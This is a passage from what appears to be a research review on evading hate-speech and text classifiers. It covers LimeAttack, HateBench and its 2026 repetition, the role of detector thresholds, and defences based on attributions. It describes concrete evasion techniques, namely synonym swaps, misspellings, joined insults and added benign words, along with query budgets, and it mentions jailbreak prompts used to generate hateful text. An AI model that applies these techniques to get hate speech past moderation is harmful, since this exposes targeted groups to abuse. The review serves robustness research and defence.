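Testing every possible masked copy of a longer post would take far too many queries, so LimeAttack makes only as many copies as the text has words, which is five for the clown post. If each word has an even chance of being masked, a copy loses both insults one time in four, and there is a 24% chance that none of the five copies does. The model would then flag all five, and the attacker would have no ranking. In a longer post, a harmless word such as "Tuesday" can get a high score if the copies the model doesn't flag also happen to lack that word.

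A classifier may also react to the gaps in masked copies, so Balkır and colleagues filled the gaps with generated text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) does something similar with a large language model, and improved on standard LIME by 34% to 135% on a common measure of how well the scores pick out important words. If that improvement holds when the classifier returns only labels, an attacker could rank words better with the same number of queries to the target.

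### Searching without a score

Like TextFooler, LimeAttack drops stop words from the ranking and replaces the remaining words with near-synonyms, starting from the top. The missing score also makes it harder to choose among those synonyms. Changing "clown" to "jester" lowers the example's score from 0.92 to 0.62, but the attacker sees only that the detector still flags the post. TextFooler would keep the replacement that lowered the score most, but a label-only attacker can't tell which one that is.

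LimeAttack therefore uses beam search, which carries several altered texts forward (about ten in these experiments) and tries the next word's synonyms on each. It sorts the candidates by their similarity to the original and keeps some of the most similar, some of the least similar and some chosen at random. If one of the texts it keeps is "you are a useless jester", changing "useless" to "hopeless" lowers the score to 0.27 and removes the flag.

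Zhu and colleagues tested this mixture against BERT on short film reviews, with up to 1,000 queries per review. The attack succeeded 39.3% of the time, compared with 35.8% when the search kept only the most similar texts, 32.1% when it chose at random and 31.5% when it kept only the least similar.

### Results with 100 queries

The main experiments used seven datasets: two of film reviews, one of news topics, one of question topics and three of sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The targets were a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, with only BERT attacked on the sentence pairs. Each attack had 1,000 texts per dataset and 100 queries per text, and counted as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words. The published formula for the success rate divides by all the texts, without excluding those that the model got wrong before the attack. The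 results for BERT were:

| Dataset | Best earlier label-only attack | LimeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 27.0% | 29.2% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 26.1% | 27.8% |
| AG News (topics) | 13.7% | 14.6% |
| Yahoo (question topics) | 36.3% | 37.4% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| MNLI, matched (sentence pairs) | 49.1% | 49.7% |
| MNLI, mismatched (sentence pairs) | 56.0% | 56.3% |

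LimeAttack had the highest success rate in all 15 pairings of model and dataset, but its average lead over the best competing attack was only 1.2 percentage points. The lead was not statistically significant in 7 of the 12 pairings outside the sentence-pair tasks, according to the researchers' t-tests. With a much larger query budget (the paper says 1,000 in one place and 2,000 in another), LimeAttack was ahead in 4 of 7 pairings, level in 1 and behind in 2.

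The 10% limit also makes these results weak evidence about posts like the clown example. MR reviews average 18 words, and the successful attacks on BERT changed 5.9% of the words, or about one per review. A second change is possible only in a text of more than 20 words. On short reviews, LimeAttack therefore succeeded mostly where a single replacement was enough, but masking several words at once is most useful when an attack needs more than one replacement.

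This makes it more important to test word deletion using only labels. Zhu and colleagues dismiss that approach as useless but report no trial of it. Deletion takes one query per word, as does LimeAttack's ranking. When replacing one word changes the label, deleting that word may often change it too.

LimeAttack compares LIME's ranking with a random order, using BERT and a limit of 1,000 queries. Ranking words with LIME raised the attack's success rate from 30.1% to 39.3% on MR and from 32.1% to 36.5% on SST-2, while changing fewer words and using slightly fewer queries. This comparison is the clearest evidence that an explanation method helps a label-only attacker.

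A different group (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reran LimeAttack with 100 queries in *PivotAttack*. Its success rate against BERT was similar to the original figures on SST-2 and Yahoo, but 11 points higher on MR, at 40.1%. PivotAttack looks for a small set of words that keeps the label the same however the rest of the text changes, which is close to Balkır and colleagues' idea of sufficiency. PivotAttack beat LimeAttack in 29 of the 30 model-dataset pairs in the paper's main results.

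Choosing the right words accounted for only part of that success. When Liang and colleagues replaced their chosen set with random words, the success rate against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp. On Yelp, the random-word version still did better than LimeAttack (11.9%).

Participants in the small human study noticed that LimeAttack often picked function words such as "of". But the original method removes stop words, so the participants may have seen the ranking as it was before that step.

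### The cost of losing the score

To see what labels alone cost an attacker, Zhu and colleagues ran LimeAttack and TextFooler without a query limit but with the same limit on changed words. TextFooler could see the scores:

| Target and dataset | Success: TextFooler | Success: LimeAttack | Queries: TextFooler | Queries: LimeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, MR | 60.9% | 62.5% | 52 | 269 |
| LSTM, MR | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50 | 253 |
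| BERT, MR | 46.5% | 47.6% | 51 | 821 |
| CNN, SST-2 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 52 | 150 |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 52.1% | 50.5% | 51 | 320 |
| CNN, AG News | 32.1% | 38.1% | 44 | 879 |
| LSTM, AG News | 30.5% | 35.4% | 47 | 975 |

LimeAttack succeeded about as often as TextFooler on the reviews and more often on the news items, but it needed 3 to 21 times as many queries. Part of its success comes from beam search, which keeps several altered texts at each step, while TextFooler keeps only one. Hiding the score hinders an attacker much more when queries are limited. With 100 queries, LimeAttack's success rate against BERT on MR was 29.2%, compared with 46.5% for TextFooler, which used 51 queries on average.

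### LIME and deletion with the score visible

Zhu and colleagues then put LIME in place of deletion in an attack that could see the scores. They ran this comparison only on MR:

| Target | Reported rate: deletion | Reported rate: LIME | Words changed: deletion | Words changed: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 1.0% | 1.0% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| LSTM | 0.6% | 0.6% | 12.3% | 12.8% |
| BERT | 8.2% | 8.1% | 16.3% | 17.4% |

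The paper labels the reported rates as attack success, but they are almost certainly the accuracy left after the attack. Jin and colleagues' attack left BERT with 11.5% accuracy on the same kind of reviews. Either way, using LIME made no real difference to how often the attack worked, and slightly more of the text was changed for all three models. The model's score already shows the effect of deleting each word, so fitting a linear model to randomly altered copies of the text adds little except noise.

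They also tested whether a more advanced method would help when only labels are visible. Besides SHAP, they tried a decision tree, which predicts the label through a series of yes-or-no questions about which words are present. The success rates were:

| Ranking method | CNN, MR: 100 queries | CNN, MR: 2,000 queries | BERT, SST-2: 100 queries | BERT, SST-2: 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 49.9% | 59.4% | 27.8% | 42.5% |
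| SHAP | 49.7% | 61.2% | 27.7% | 44.3% |
| Decision tree | 50.1% | 61.6% | 27.9% | 44.1% |

With 100 queries, the three methods were within half a point of each other. The number of labels limits all of them. Eighteen yes-or-no labels can form 262,144 different patterns, but eighteen words can be ranked by importance in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, so the labels can at best identify a few important words. With 2,000 queries, SHAP and the decision tree beat LIME by about two points.

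### How much explanation tools help an attacker

These results conflict less than they seem to with the reported gains from LIME and SHAP. Gao and colleagues' gains from LIME came only on long texts, and MR reviews are very short. Chai and colleagues' gains from SHAP are plausible if their attack had enough queries to benefit from it.

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, also got mixed results when the attack could use the model's scores. They compared LIME with masking one word at a time in seven settings, using a measure that combines attack success with similarity to the original text. LIME did better in three settings and masking in four, and LIME used 1.7 to 7.5 times as many queries. On Twitter rumours, the attack fooled BERT 70% of the time with LIME and 90% with masking. For one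 model and dataset, the better method depended on the search settings, so the small differences may not mean much.

On short posts, LIME and SHAP offer little to an attacker who can see scores, because deleting words provides much the same information with fewer queries. Denying such an attacker explanation software would achieve almost nothing, while hiding the score would force the attack to use considerably more queries. For an attacker who sees only labels, LIME's ranking gains perhaps four to nine points over a random order. But a decision tree does just as well, so most of the benefit probably comes from masking words in groups, which doesn't require an explanation tool.

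### Language models

The original tests on language models are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues asked five models to classify 100 film reviews each, without training them on the task. LimeAttack's success rate ranged from 25% on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to 61% on GPT-3, with a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points.

Liang and colleagues more recently reported that LimeAttack, with 100 queries on MR, succeeded 51.2% of the time against Gemma 3 and 43.1% against a small version of Qwen2.5, neither of which had been trained on the task. Training Qwen2.5 on the task lowered the success rate from 43.1% to 30.0% on MR and from 13.5% to 3.7% on Yelp. A language model trained specifically to detect hate speech may therefore be harder to fool than one that follows a written instruction, although this would need testing on hate speech.

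Label-only attacks can succeed much more often if they can change more words. In *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), they fooled a GPT-4o model on 71.7% of short film reviews with 50 queries each, but even the attack that changed the fewest words changed about a fifth of them. Against BERT with 100 queries, the label-only attacks reached 93.6%, more than three times LimeAttack's original rate under the 10% limit. Volunteers who read the altered reviews from the best of these attacks on BERT gave them the original label only 70.4% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' judges did so 76.7% of the time for LimeAttack's reviews and 81.2% for the unaltered ones. The two studies used different judges and reviews, but allowing more changes probably does lose some of the meaning.

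An attacker can also skip word rankings. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite whole claims using only a misinformation detector's decisions. The rewrites fooled modern systems 20% to 40% of the time, with at most ten queries per claim.

### Defended models

Training BERT to resist synonym attacks made LimeAttack less successful but didn't stop it. On SNLI, its success rate fell from 29.1% to 24.5% after training with Yoo and Qi's A2T method, and to 15.8% with ASCC, which trains a model against combinations of synonyms. ASCC helped less on the film reviews. On MR, for example, it lowered the rate from 29.2% to 23.4%.

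Zhu and colleagues also retrained a CNN after adding 1,000 reviews altered by LimeAttack to its training data. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 80.3% to 81.5%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 38.2% to 35.1%. Adding one batch of altered texts therefore probably gives a defender little protection.

### The step to hate speech

None of the seven datasets contains hate speech, so applying these results to hate-speech detectors is an inference. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) had already named toxic-content detection as a use for label-only attacks, and LimeAttack's method does not depend on the topic. But LimeAttack's success rates, like those of Jin and colleagues' fake-news attack, count label changes in both directions. Many hateful posts also contain several words that would each be enough to get the post flagged, and LimeAttack's 10% limit would rule out changing two of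 them in a post of 20 words or fewer.

The query budget may be unrealistic too. Zhu and colleagues chose 100 queries with programming interfaces in mind, one of which allowed about 200 calls a minute. On a social media platform, an attacker without such an interface would have to publish each masked copy and wait to see whether it stayed up. Guo and colleagues point out that sending many similar texts also makes an attacker easier to notice. A platform could suspend the account before the attacker collected enough labels to rank the words.

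## HateBench and its 2026 repetition: how often detectors are evaded

People evaded hate-speech detectors before they had scores showing which words most influenced a detector's decision. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven detectors from earlier research. They evaded all seven by introducing typos, changing word boundaries and adding innocuous words, without ranking the words in a post or computing attributions.

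The clown detector shows why such crude changes can work. If someone joins the two insults as "uselessclown", the detector has no weight for the new string and the score falls to 0.12, but a reader still sees both insults. Adding a word can also work. If training had given "thanks" a weight of −2.0 because it appears mostly in harmless posts, adding it to the end of the post would lower the score from 0.82 to 0.38. LIME, SHAP and deletion importance could not have identified "thanks", because they score only words already in the post.

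*HateVersarial* (2022) attacked detectors that classify Twitter users instead of single posts. It looked for the most influential account features and tried to change as few of them as possible.

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on importance-guided attacks against hate-speech detectors. It reports every success rate for five attacks on three detectors, whereas Kumbam and colleagues showed their robustness results only in charts. A second group repeated the HateBench experiments in 2026.

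### The texts and the detectors

Shen and colleagues prompted six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to write positive, neutral or negative text about 34 groups of people. They sent each request with and without jailbreak prompts, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's safeguards. After they removed 3,178 refusals, human annotators labelled 3,641 of the remaining 7,838 texts hateful and 4,197 not hateful.

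The median text has 50 words. That is far longer than the film reviews in the LimeAttack experiments, which averaged 18, and it gives an attack more words to change. The texts are also easier to classify than real comments. Google's Perspective had an F1 score of 0.82 on them and 0.68 on comments written by people. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hateful texts that the detector finds.)

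The researchers tested eight detectors and attacked three of them:

- Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw runs as an online service
- text-moderation, an online service from OpenAI
- TweetHate, an open model based on RoBERTa, which anyone can download

The three detectors had F1 scores of 0.82, 0.85 and 0.86. The researchers attacked 120 hateful texts that all three had flagged, so every success is a hateful text that a detector no longer flagged, whereas the fake-news and film-review rates count label changes in either direction. HateBench's rates leave out the hateful texts that a detector misses without any attack, which were about 13% for Perspective.

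### Five attacks

The attacker in these experiments can see the detector's score. Four of the five attacks rank words by importance before changing any. DeepWordBug misspells the top-ranked words, and TextFooler replaces them with near-synonyms. TextBugger first finds the most important sentences, then the most important words in them, which it misspells or replaces with synonyms.

The fourth, PWWS, also considers whether a good replacement exists. It ranks each word by

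$$R(w)=\text{softmax}\bigl(I(w)\bigr)\times\Delta(w)$$

I(w) is the word's importance, which PWWS measures by replacing the word with a placeholder. Softmax turns the importance scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and Δ(w) is the largest drop in the detector's score from replacing the word with a synonym. In the clown post, "clown" has a share of 0.26 and replacing it with "jester" lowers the score by 0.44, so its product is 0.26 × 0.44, or 0.115. The product for "useless" is 0.23 × 0.32, or 0.074, so PWWS replaces "clown" first.

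If the developer has given "jester" the same weight as "clown", and the attack has no other synonym to try, Δ for "clown" drops to zero and PWWS starts with "useless". TextFooler would still start with "clown" and waste queries on it. PWWS avoids this, but it has to test the synonyms of every word before it changes anything.

The fifth attack doesn't rank words at all. It asks BLOOMZ-3B, a small language model, to paraphrase the whole text.

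| Attack | Perspective | text-moderation | TweetHate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 78.2% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 82–126 |
| TextBugger (typos and synonyms) | 84.9% | 83.3% | 78.3% | 131–194 |
| PWWS (synonyms) | 93.3% | 90.3% | 88.3% | 456–504 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.5% | 207–329 |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% | 93.9% | 83.3% | 11–19 |

TextFooler evaded all three detectors more often than any other attack while changing only 11% to 12% of the words. DeepWordBug also ranks words by importance, so its typos, not its ranking, are probably the reason it succeeded much less often. The Wrocław group found the reverse, with removing letters usually working better than substituting synonyms, but it left names unchanged and required a much closer match with the original text.

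The experiments don't show how much the ranking contributed, because none of the attacks targeted words in random order for comparison. The paraphrases removed most flags without any ranking. A random order might have succeeded nearly as often as the ranked order, as it usually did for Yoo and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues write that most queries are used to find the important words, which is probably right for DeepWordBug. But the dataset's texts average 66 words, so ranking the words by deleting each in turn takes about 67 queries, and TextFooler used between 207 and 329. It must have used most of them to test synonyms. An attacker can instead send these queries to a substitute model trained on the target's outputs, but texts prepared this way fooled the real detectors much less often.

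The three detectors had similar F1 scores, and attacks on them had similar average success rates, so comparing them can't establish whether a more accurate detector is harder to fool. Accuracy doesn't predict the robustness of language models used as moderators. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 had accuracies of 83.9% and 84.8%, but lost 24.5% and 48.5% of that accuracy under the attack that lowered each model's accuracy most.

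### Evasions that are no longer hateful

An altered text that is no longer flagged counts as an evasion only if it is still hateful. Three of HateBench's authors therefore read the altered versions of 30 texts for each attack and detector. They counted a version as equally hateful if it was still hateful and still about the same group.

Between 71% and 100% of the altered texts passed this test for the four attacks that rank words, but only 35% to 44% of the paraphrases did. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives a rough estimate of how often each attack got real hate speech past the detector:

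| Attack | Perspective | text-moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| TextBugger | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| PWWS | 67% | 75% | 68% |
| TextFooler | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 81% | 92% | 95% |
| Paraphrase | 29% | 42% | 33% |

By success rate, the paraphrase attack ranked second on text-moderation, third on TweetHate and fourth on Perspective, but by this estimate it is clearly last on all three. It ranks higher by success rate because that measure counts every text that loses its flag, and paraphrasing a hateful text often makes it harmless. BLOOMZ-3B is also an old and weak model, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current one would perform.

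The fifth row comes from a version of TextFooler that is not allowed to change words that name a group. Group names are among the words that influence these detectors most, so an attack that follows the ranking often changes them, and the text may then no longer be about the group. Protecting the names lowered the success rate on Perspective from 96.6% to 85.2% but raised the share of texts that were still hateful from 73.3% to 95.4%. By this estimate, the restricted attack is more dangerous on all three detectors, although its success rate is lower. Each share is based on at most 30 texts, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

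The word that most influences the detector may also be essential to the attacker's message, which makes an importance ranking less useful to the attacker. Studies of film reviews don't show this limitation.

### The 2026 repetition

Becker and colleagues repeated the attacks in a study from September 2026, mostly using HateBench's attack code. They used three sets of 120 hateful texts: the original 120, a new random sample from the same dataset, and a sample from a new dataset they generated.

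The new dataset was harder to produce. GPT-4 had written 321 hateful texts for HateBench but wrote none this time, and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, also wrote none. The hateful texts came from Mistral-7B and five of the older models. The new sample therefore tests whether the results hold for other texts, but it provides little evidence about hate speech from the strongest current models. GPT-5-mini labelled the new texts, and its labels matched human labels on 788 of the 900 texts that the researchers checked.

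For the two detectors that appear in both studies, the success rates were:

| Attack and detector | Original texts | Fresh sample | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, Perspective | 77.3% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| TextBugger, Perspective | 86.6% | 76.7% | 89.2% |
| PWWS, Perspective | 93.3% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| TextFooler, Perspective | 96.6% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| TextFooler (names unchanged), Perspective | 85.7% | 76.7% | 80.8% |
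| Paraphrase, Perspective | 84.9% | 79.8% | 84.2% |
| DeepWordBug, TweetHate | 76.7% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| TextBugger, TweetHate | 77.5% | 69.4% | 65.5% |
| PWWS, TweetHate | 88.3% | 84.7% | 88.2% |
| TextFooler, TweetHate | 97.5% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| TextFooler (names unchanged), TweetHate | 91.7% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| Paraphrase, TweetHate | 88.3% | 79.8% | 83.3% |

On the original texts, eight of the twelve rates were within one percentage point of HateBench's. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.96, where 1 would mean both studies ranked the twelve combinations of attack and detector in the same order.

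This is good evidence that the published code does what the HateBench paper describes, but it isn't an independent test of the finding. TweetHate is a fixed model, so running the same attack on the same texts should give the same result, and for PWWS and TextFooler it did, to the last decimal. The fresh sample is a better test. Its rates were 6.2 points lower on average than those on the original texts, but their order was much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

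TextFooler had the highest success rate on both detectors in all three sets. The ranking of the other attacks was less consistent. On Perspective, PWWS was well ahead of TextBugger on the original texts but 7.5 points behind it on the new dataset.

Becker and colleagues also reread altered texts, but only ten for each combination of attack and detector. The paraphrases did worst, as in HateBench. When TextFooler left group names unchanged, its success rate fell by about nine percentage points on average, and it usually needed 9% to 72% more queries.

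The repetition gives a more realistic estimate of how long an attack takes. Perspective's free service accepted one request per second, so TextFooler needed over five minutes for each text. HateBench reports 38 seconds, so its experiments must have had a higher limit. A platform can slow these attacks considerably just by limiting requests, although attacking 120 texts would still take only about 11 hours.

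### How the threshold moves a success rate

In the clown detector, changing "useless" to "hopeless" lowers the post's score from 0.82 to 0.50, and changing "clown" to "jester" lowers it to 0.38. If an attacker may change only one word, either change removes the flag at a threshold of 0.6, only replacing "clown" works at 0.5, and neither works at 0.35. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends on the threshold the operator chooses. However, the two lower thresholds also flag the harmless remark about the clown at the party.

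A success rate therefore means little without the detector's threshold. The HateBench paper doesn't state the thresholds, so Becker and colleagues had to recover them from the published files and from the paper's authors. The thresholds were 0.356 for Perspective, 0.5 for TweetHate and 0.37 for text-moderation.

They also found that Shen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.055 to select texts that text-moderation had flagged, but a threshold of 0.37 to test the altered texts. An unaltered text that scored 0.12 would therefore count as flagged during the selection and as unflagged during the test. Six of the 120 original texts, or 5%, scored between the two thresholds.

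If HateBench counted those six as evasions, they inflated its results for text-moderation. An attack that succeeded on 83 of the other 114 texts (72.8%) would appear to succeed on 89 of 120 (74.2%). An attack that succeeded on none of the 114 would still appear to succeed on 6 of 120 (5%).

But the published rates suggest that HateBench left out the six samples. DeepWordBug's rate for text-moderation is 72.8%, which is 83 out of 114 and doesn't match any whole number out of 120. TextFooler's 97.4% also fits 111 out of 114 but no whole number out of 120. The selection was mistaken, but this probably didn't inflate the final success rates.

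### How the sample moves a success rate

Becker and colleagues suggest that the mismatch made the original texts unrealistically easy to misclassify, and that borderline texts making up 5% of the set could explain a drop of about six points on the fresh sample. This seems unlikely, because the 6.2-point drop is for Perspective and TweetHate, whose thresholds were the same in both steps. The six borderline texts might also have been easy for these two detectors to misclassify, but even if every attack had succeeded on all six, removing them would lower the success rates by at most 1.2 points. For example, DeepWordBug's success rate on TweetHate would fall from 76.7% (92 of 120) to 75.4% (86 of 114).

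They also point out that only 83% of the original 120 texts came from jailbroken models, compared with 95% of the texts that Shen and colleagues could have drawn. This difference can't explain much either. The attacks' success rate on the original texts averaged about 87%. Even if the attacks had succeeded on every text from a model that wasn't jailbroken, their success rate on the texts from jailbroken models would have been about 84%, and raising the jailbroken share to 95% would lower the average by about two points.

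The remaining explanation, which the researchers also mention, is chance. With 120 texts and a true rate of 85%, the 95% margin of error is about 6.4 points, and two such samples can easily differ by nine points. Their statistical test suggests that the drop is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0012), but it treats the twelve rates as independent even though they all come from the same two sets of texts. A few texts in the fresh sample on which attacks tend to fail would have lowered many of the rates at once.

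TextFooler's success rate against Perspective was 97% on the original texts, 88% on the fresh sample and 92% on the new dataset. These figures support the claim that the attack usually works, but not a claim that one detector is three points more robust than another. Measuring a single success rate near 90% to within two points would require nearly 900 texts.

### OpenAI's newer model

OpenAI replaced text-moderation with omni-moderation, which it built on GPT-4o and announced in OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). Becker and colleagues attacked the newer model with the same texts:

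| Attack | text-moderation, original texts | omni-moderation, original texts | omni-moderation, fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| TextFooler, group names unchanged | 95.5% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% | 91.5% |

The reported improvement of about five points is the average size of the six changes, regardless of direction. When TextFooler's rise is counted as a rise rather than a fall, the success rate on the original texts fell by 4.2 points on average. Without the attack that leaves group names unchanged, the average fall was only 2.5 points.

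The 13-point fall in the restricted TextFooler attack's success rate is the strongest evidence that the newer model, omni-moderation, is harder to evade, because the texts this attack alters nearly always stay hateful. But some of the fall may come from a difference between the studies. On TweetHate, a detector that hasn't changed, ordinary TextFooler had exactly the same success rate in both studies, while the restricted version's rate fell from 95.2% to 91.7%. The two studies must have used the restricted version on different texts or protected different words, and either difference could also have lowered its success rate on omni-moderation.

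The threshold is another difficulty, because the repetition used 0.37 for omni-moderation, the same as for its predecessor, but two models can give the same text quite different scores. OpenAI warns developers that policies based on its scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the model. If omni-moderation generally gives higher scores, it will look more robust at 0.37 but also flag more harmless texts. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that both models flag the same share of harmless texts, then attack both.

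The newer model is probably a little harder to evade, but simple misspellings still removed the flag from about 70% of the texts. Of the ten successful misspelt texts that the researchers read, eight were as hateful as before. The improvement probably wasn't a response to HateBench, although the HateBench team had sent their draft to OpenAI and Google. The version that Becker and colleagues tested dates from September 2024, four months before the HateBench paper appeared online.

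### Which of the services still run

One of the two commercial services in HateBench has closed, and the other is about to. OpenAI shut down text-moderation on 27 October 2025, according to its *Deprecations*. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests from new users in February, and its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December as the last day. OpenAI still offers omni-moderation, which isn't on its current list of retirements, although the list does include the GPT-4o models, which close in January 2027.

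HateBench's figures for the commercial services are therefore mostly a historical record. Even while a service is running, its results can go out of date without notice. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and reports that Google retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. When researchers rescored one well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A change of that size could affect an attack's success rate far more than the choice between PWWS and TextFooler. Studies also often failed to report their thresholds, which makes it hard to tell whether the detector, the threshold or the attack caused a result.

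Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can study the model after it closes. Those scores can't be used to repeat the attacks, because an attack needs scores for newly altered texts. Of the three detectors that HateBench attacked, only TweetHate will still be available for repeating the attacks, because researchers can keep their own copy of the model.

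## Using attributions to repair detectors and spot altered text

A detector's developer can compute the same word scores as an attacker, usually more easily, because the developer has the model itself. Researchers have used the scores to find words that mislead a model and then retrain it, and to check incoming texts for signs of tampering.

Such defences need to be tested against attackers who know about them. A defence that stops every ready-made attack may still fail when an attacker searches for texts that get past both the detector and the defence.

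### Retraining on the words that misled a model

In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) run a model on labelled texts that it didn't see in training. For each text that the model gets wrong, they use LIME or SHAP to find the word that pushed it hardest towards the wrong label. They then put that word at the front of texts that the model had classified correctly. If this changes the model's prediction for a text, the altered text becomes an adversarial example, and they retrain the model on these examples with the correct labels. The method needs only the model's decisions.

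This can repair the version of the clown detector that gives "thanks" a weight of −2.0. That detector would miss "Thanks for nothing, clown", which scores 0.12, and LIME would show that "thanks" was responsible. The developer puts "thanks" in front of "you are a useless clown", and the detector no longer flags it. The developer then labels the longer post hateful and retrains the detector, which moves the weight of "thanks" towards zero.

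Adding some words to a text changes its meaning. In one of the paper's examples, adding "enjoy" to a negative film review made it arguably positive. Bayer and colleagues therefore tried two filters. The count filter discards a word if it changes the label of more than 30% of the texts in a class. The indicator filter discards a word if it also explains more than 1% of the model's correct predictions for a class.

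The indicator filter could discard the words that most need fixing. "Thanks" would explain many correct decisions to leave a post up, so the filter would probably drop it. It would probably also drop group names that a detector treats as sufficient for hate speech, since those names explain many correct flags too.

To check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, two annotators labelled 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of six test sets. On three sets, their accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower for the altered texts; on film reviews, for example, it fell from 88% to 75%. On the other three, it rose or barely changed. Roughly one altered text in eight in the first three sets probably no longer matched its label, although Bayer and colleagues describe the examples as very high quality.

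### What the retraining achieved

The retrained models were versions of DistilBERT. Bayer and colleagues tested them on Adversarial GLUE, a benchmark of altered texts that people had checked. It covers film reviews and several tasks with pairs of sentences, such as judging whether two questions ask the same thing. None of it is hate speech. The accuracies were:

| Adversarial examples used in training | Film reviews | Question pairs | Average of six sets |
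|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| XAI-Attack with LIME, no filter | 45.9% | 78.2% | 61.0% |
| XAI-Attack with LIME, indicator filter | 45.3% | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| XAI-Attack with LIME, count filter | 38.5% | 67.9% | 50.6% |
| XAI-Attack with SHAP, no filter | 39.2% | 56.4% | 43.5% |
| BAE | 44.6% | 74.4% | 52.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 42.6% | 61.5% | 52.4% |

The largest gain, 23 percentage points, is on the question pairs. Every accuracy reported for that task corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 78, so the gain is apparently 18 more correct answers, and the lead over training on BAE's examples is only three answers. The average over the six sets is better evidence that the method helps. It is about eight percentage points higher than the average for BAE.

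The attribution method made a big difference. With SHAP, the retrained models did slightly worse on average than models trained without adversarial examples. Bayer and colleagues found that the words SHAP picked had little relation to the labels.

Retraining with LIME and the indicator filter lowered accuracy on four ordinary test sets by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Part of this loss may be an artefact of the test sets, which often share the biases of the training data. In the film reviews, "strain" appeared in 70 negative and 36 positive training examples, and adding it to the front of positive reviews made the model classify 1,511 of them as negative. But all three validation reviews that contain "strain" are negative, so treating the word as a sign of a negative review doesn't lower a model's accuracy on them.

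Many of the misleading words also worked on other models. Bayer and colleagues gave the altered film reviews to a second DistilBERT, which classified 19% correctly, and to BERT and RoBERTa, which classified 34% and 62% correctly. The annotators classified 75% correctly, so some of the models' errors come from reviews whose meaning had changed. Because misleading words can work across models, a developer could look for them using a small model, but an attacker could also find them using a substitute for the target model.

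The study doesn't test an attacker who knows about the retraining. The benchmark's altered texts already existed, so nobody had searched for weaknesses in the repaired models. An attacker could run XAI-Attack again on a repaired model to find any remaining misleading words, but the study doesn't measure how many there would be.

### Recognising altered texts from their SHAP values

A platform can also leave its detector unchanged and add a second classifier to flag altered texts. Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, trained such a classifier on SHAP values, which measure how much each word pushed the target model towards each label. The classifier receives these values for the first 100 words of a text, but not the words themselves.

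The target was an LSTM that reads a text in both directions. Huber and colleagues attacked it with PWWS, the synonym attack that also appears in HateBench, and computed SHAP values for equal numbers of original and altered texts. They then trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network to tell the two apart. The best F1 scores were:

| Dataset | Texts, half of them altered | Best SHAP-based classifier | Earlier method based on word frequency |
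|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 100,000 | 0.91 | not reported |
| IMDb film reviews | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 3,162 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Yelp reviews | 940 | 0.94 | not reported |

The classifier did worst on SST-2, whose short reviews are closest in length to social media posts. On AG News, its performance levelled off after 3,000 to 4,000 training texts, so a platform wouldn't need a huge collection of attacks.

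This success may be partly because PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, so an altered text's score is often only just on the wrong side of the threshold. SHAP values add up to the difference between a text's score and a baseline, so they reveal how close the score is to the threshold. In the clown example, "you are a useless jester" scores 0.38, whereas a post with neither insult scores 0.12. A classifier could do quite well just by looking for scores a little below the threshold. A linear support vector machine, which can't easily pick out a middle range, reached only 0.67 on AG News, compared with 0.90 for the nonlinear version.

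If this explanation is right, an attacker could avoid the check by changing another word or two after the flag disappears. Huber and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the check, or a simpler classifier that used only the target's score.

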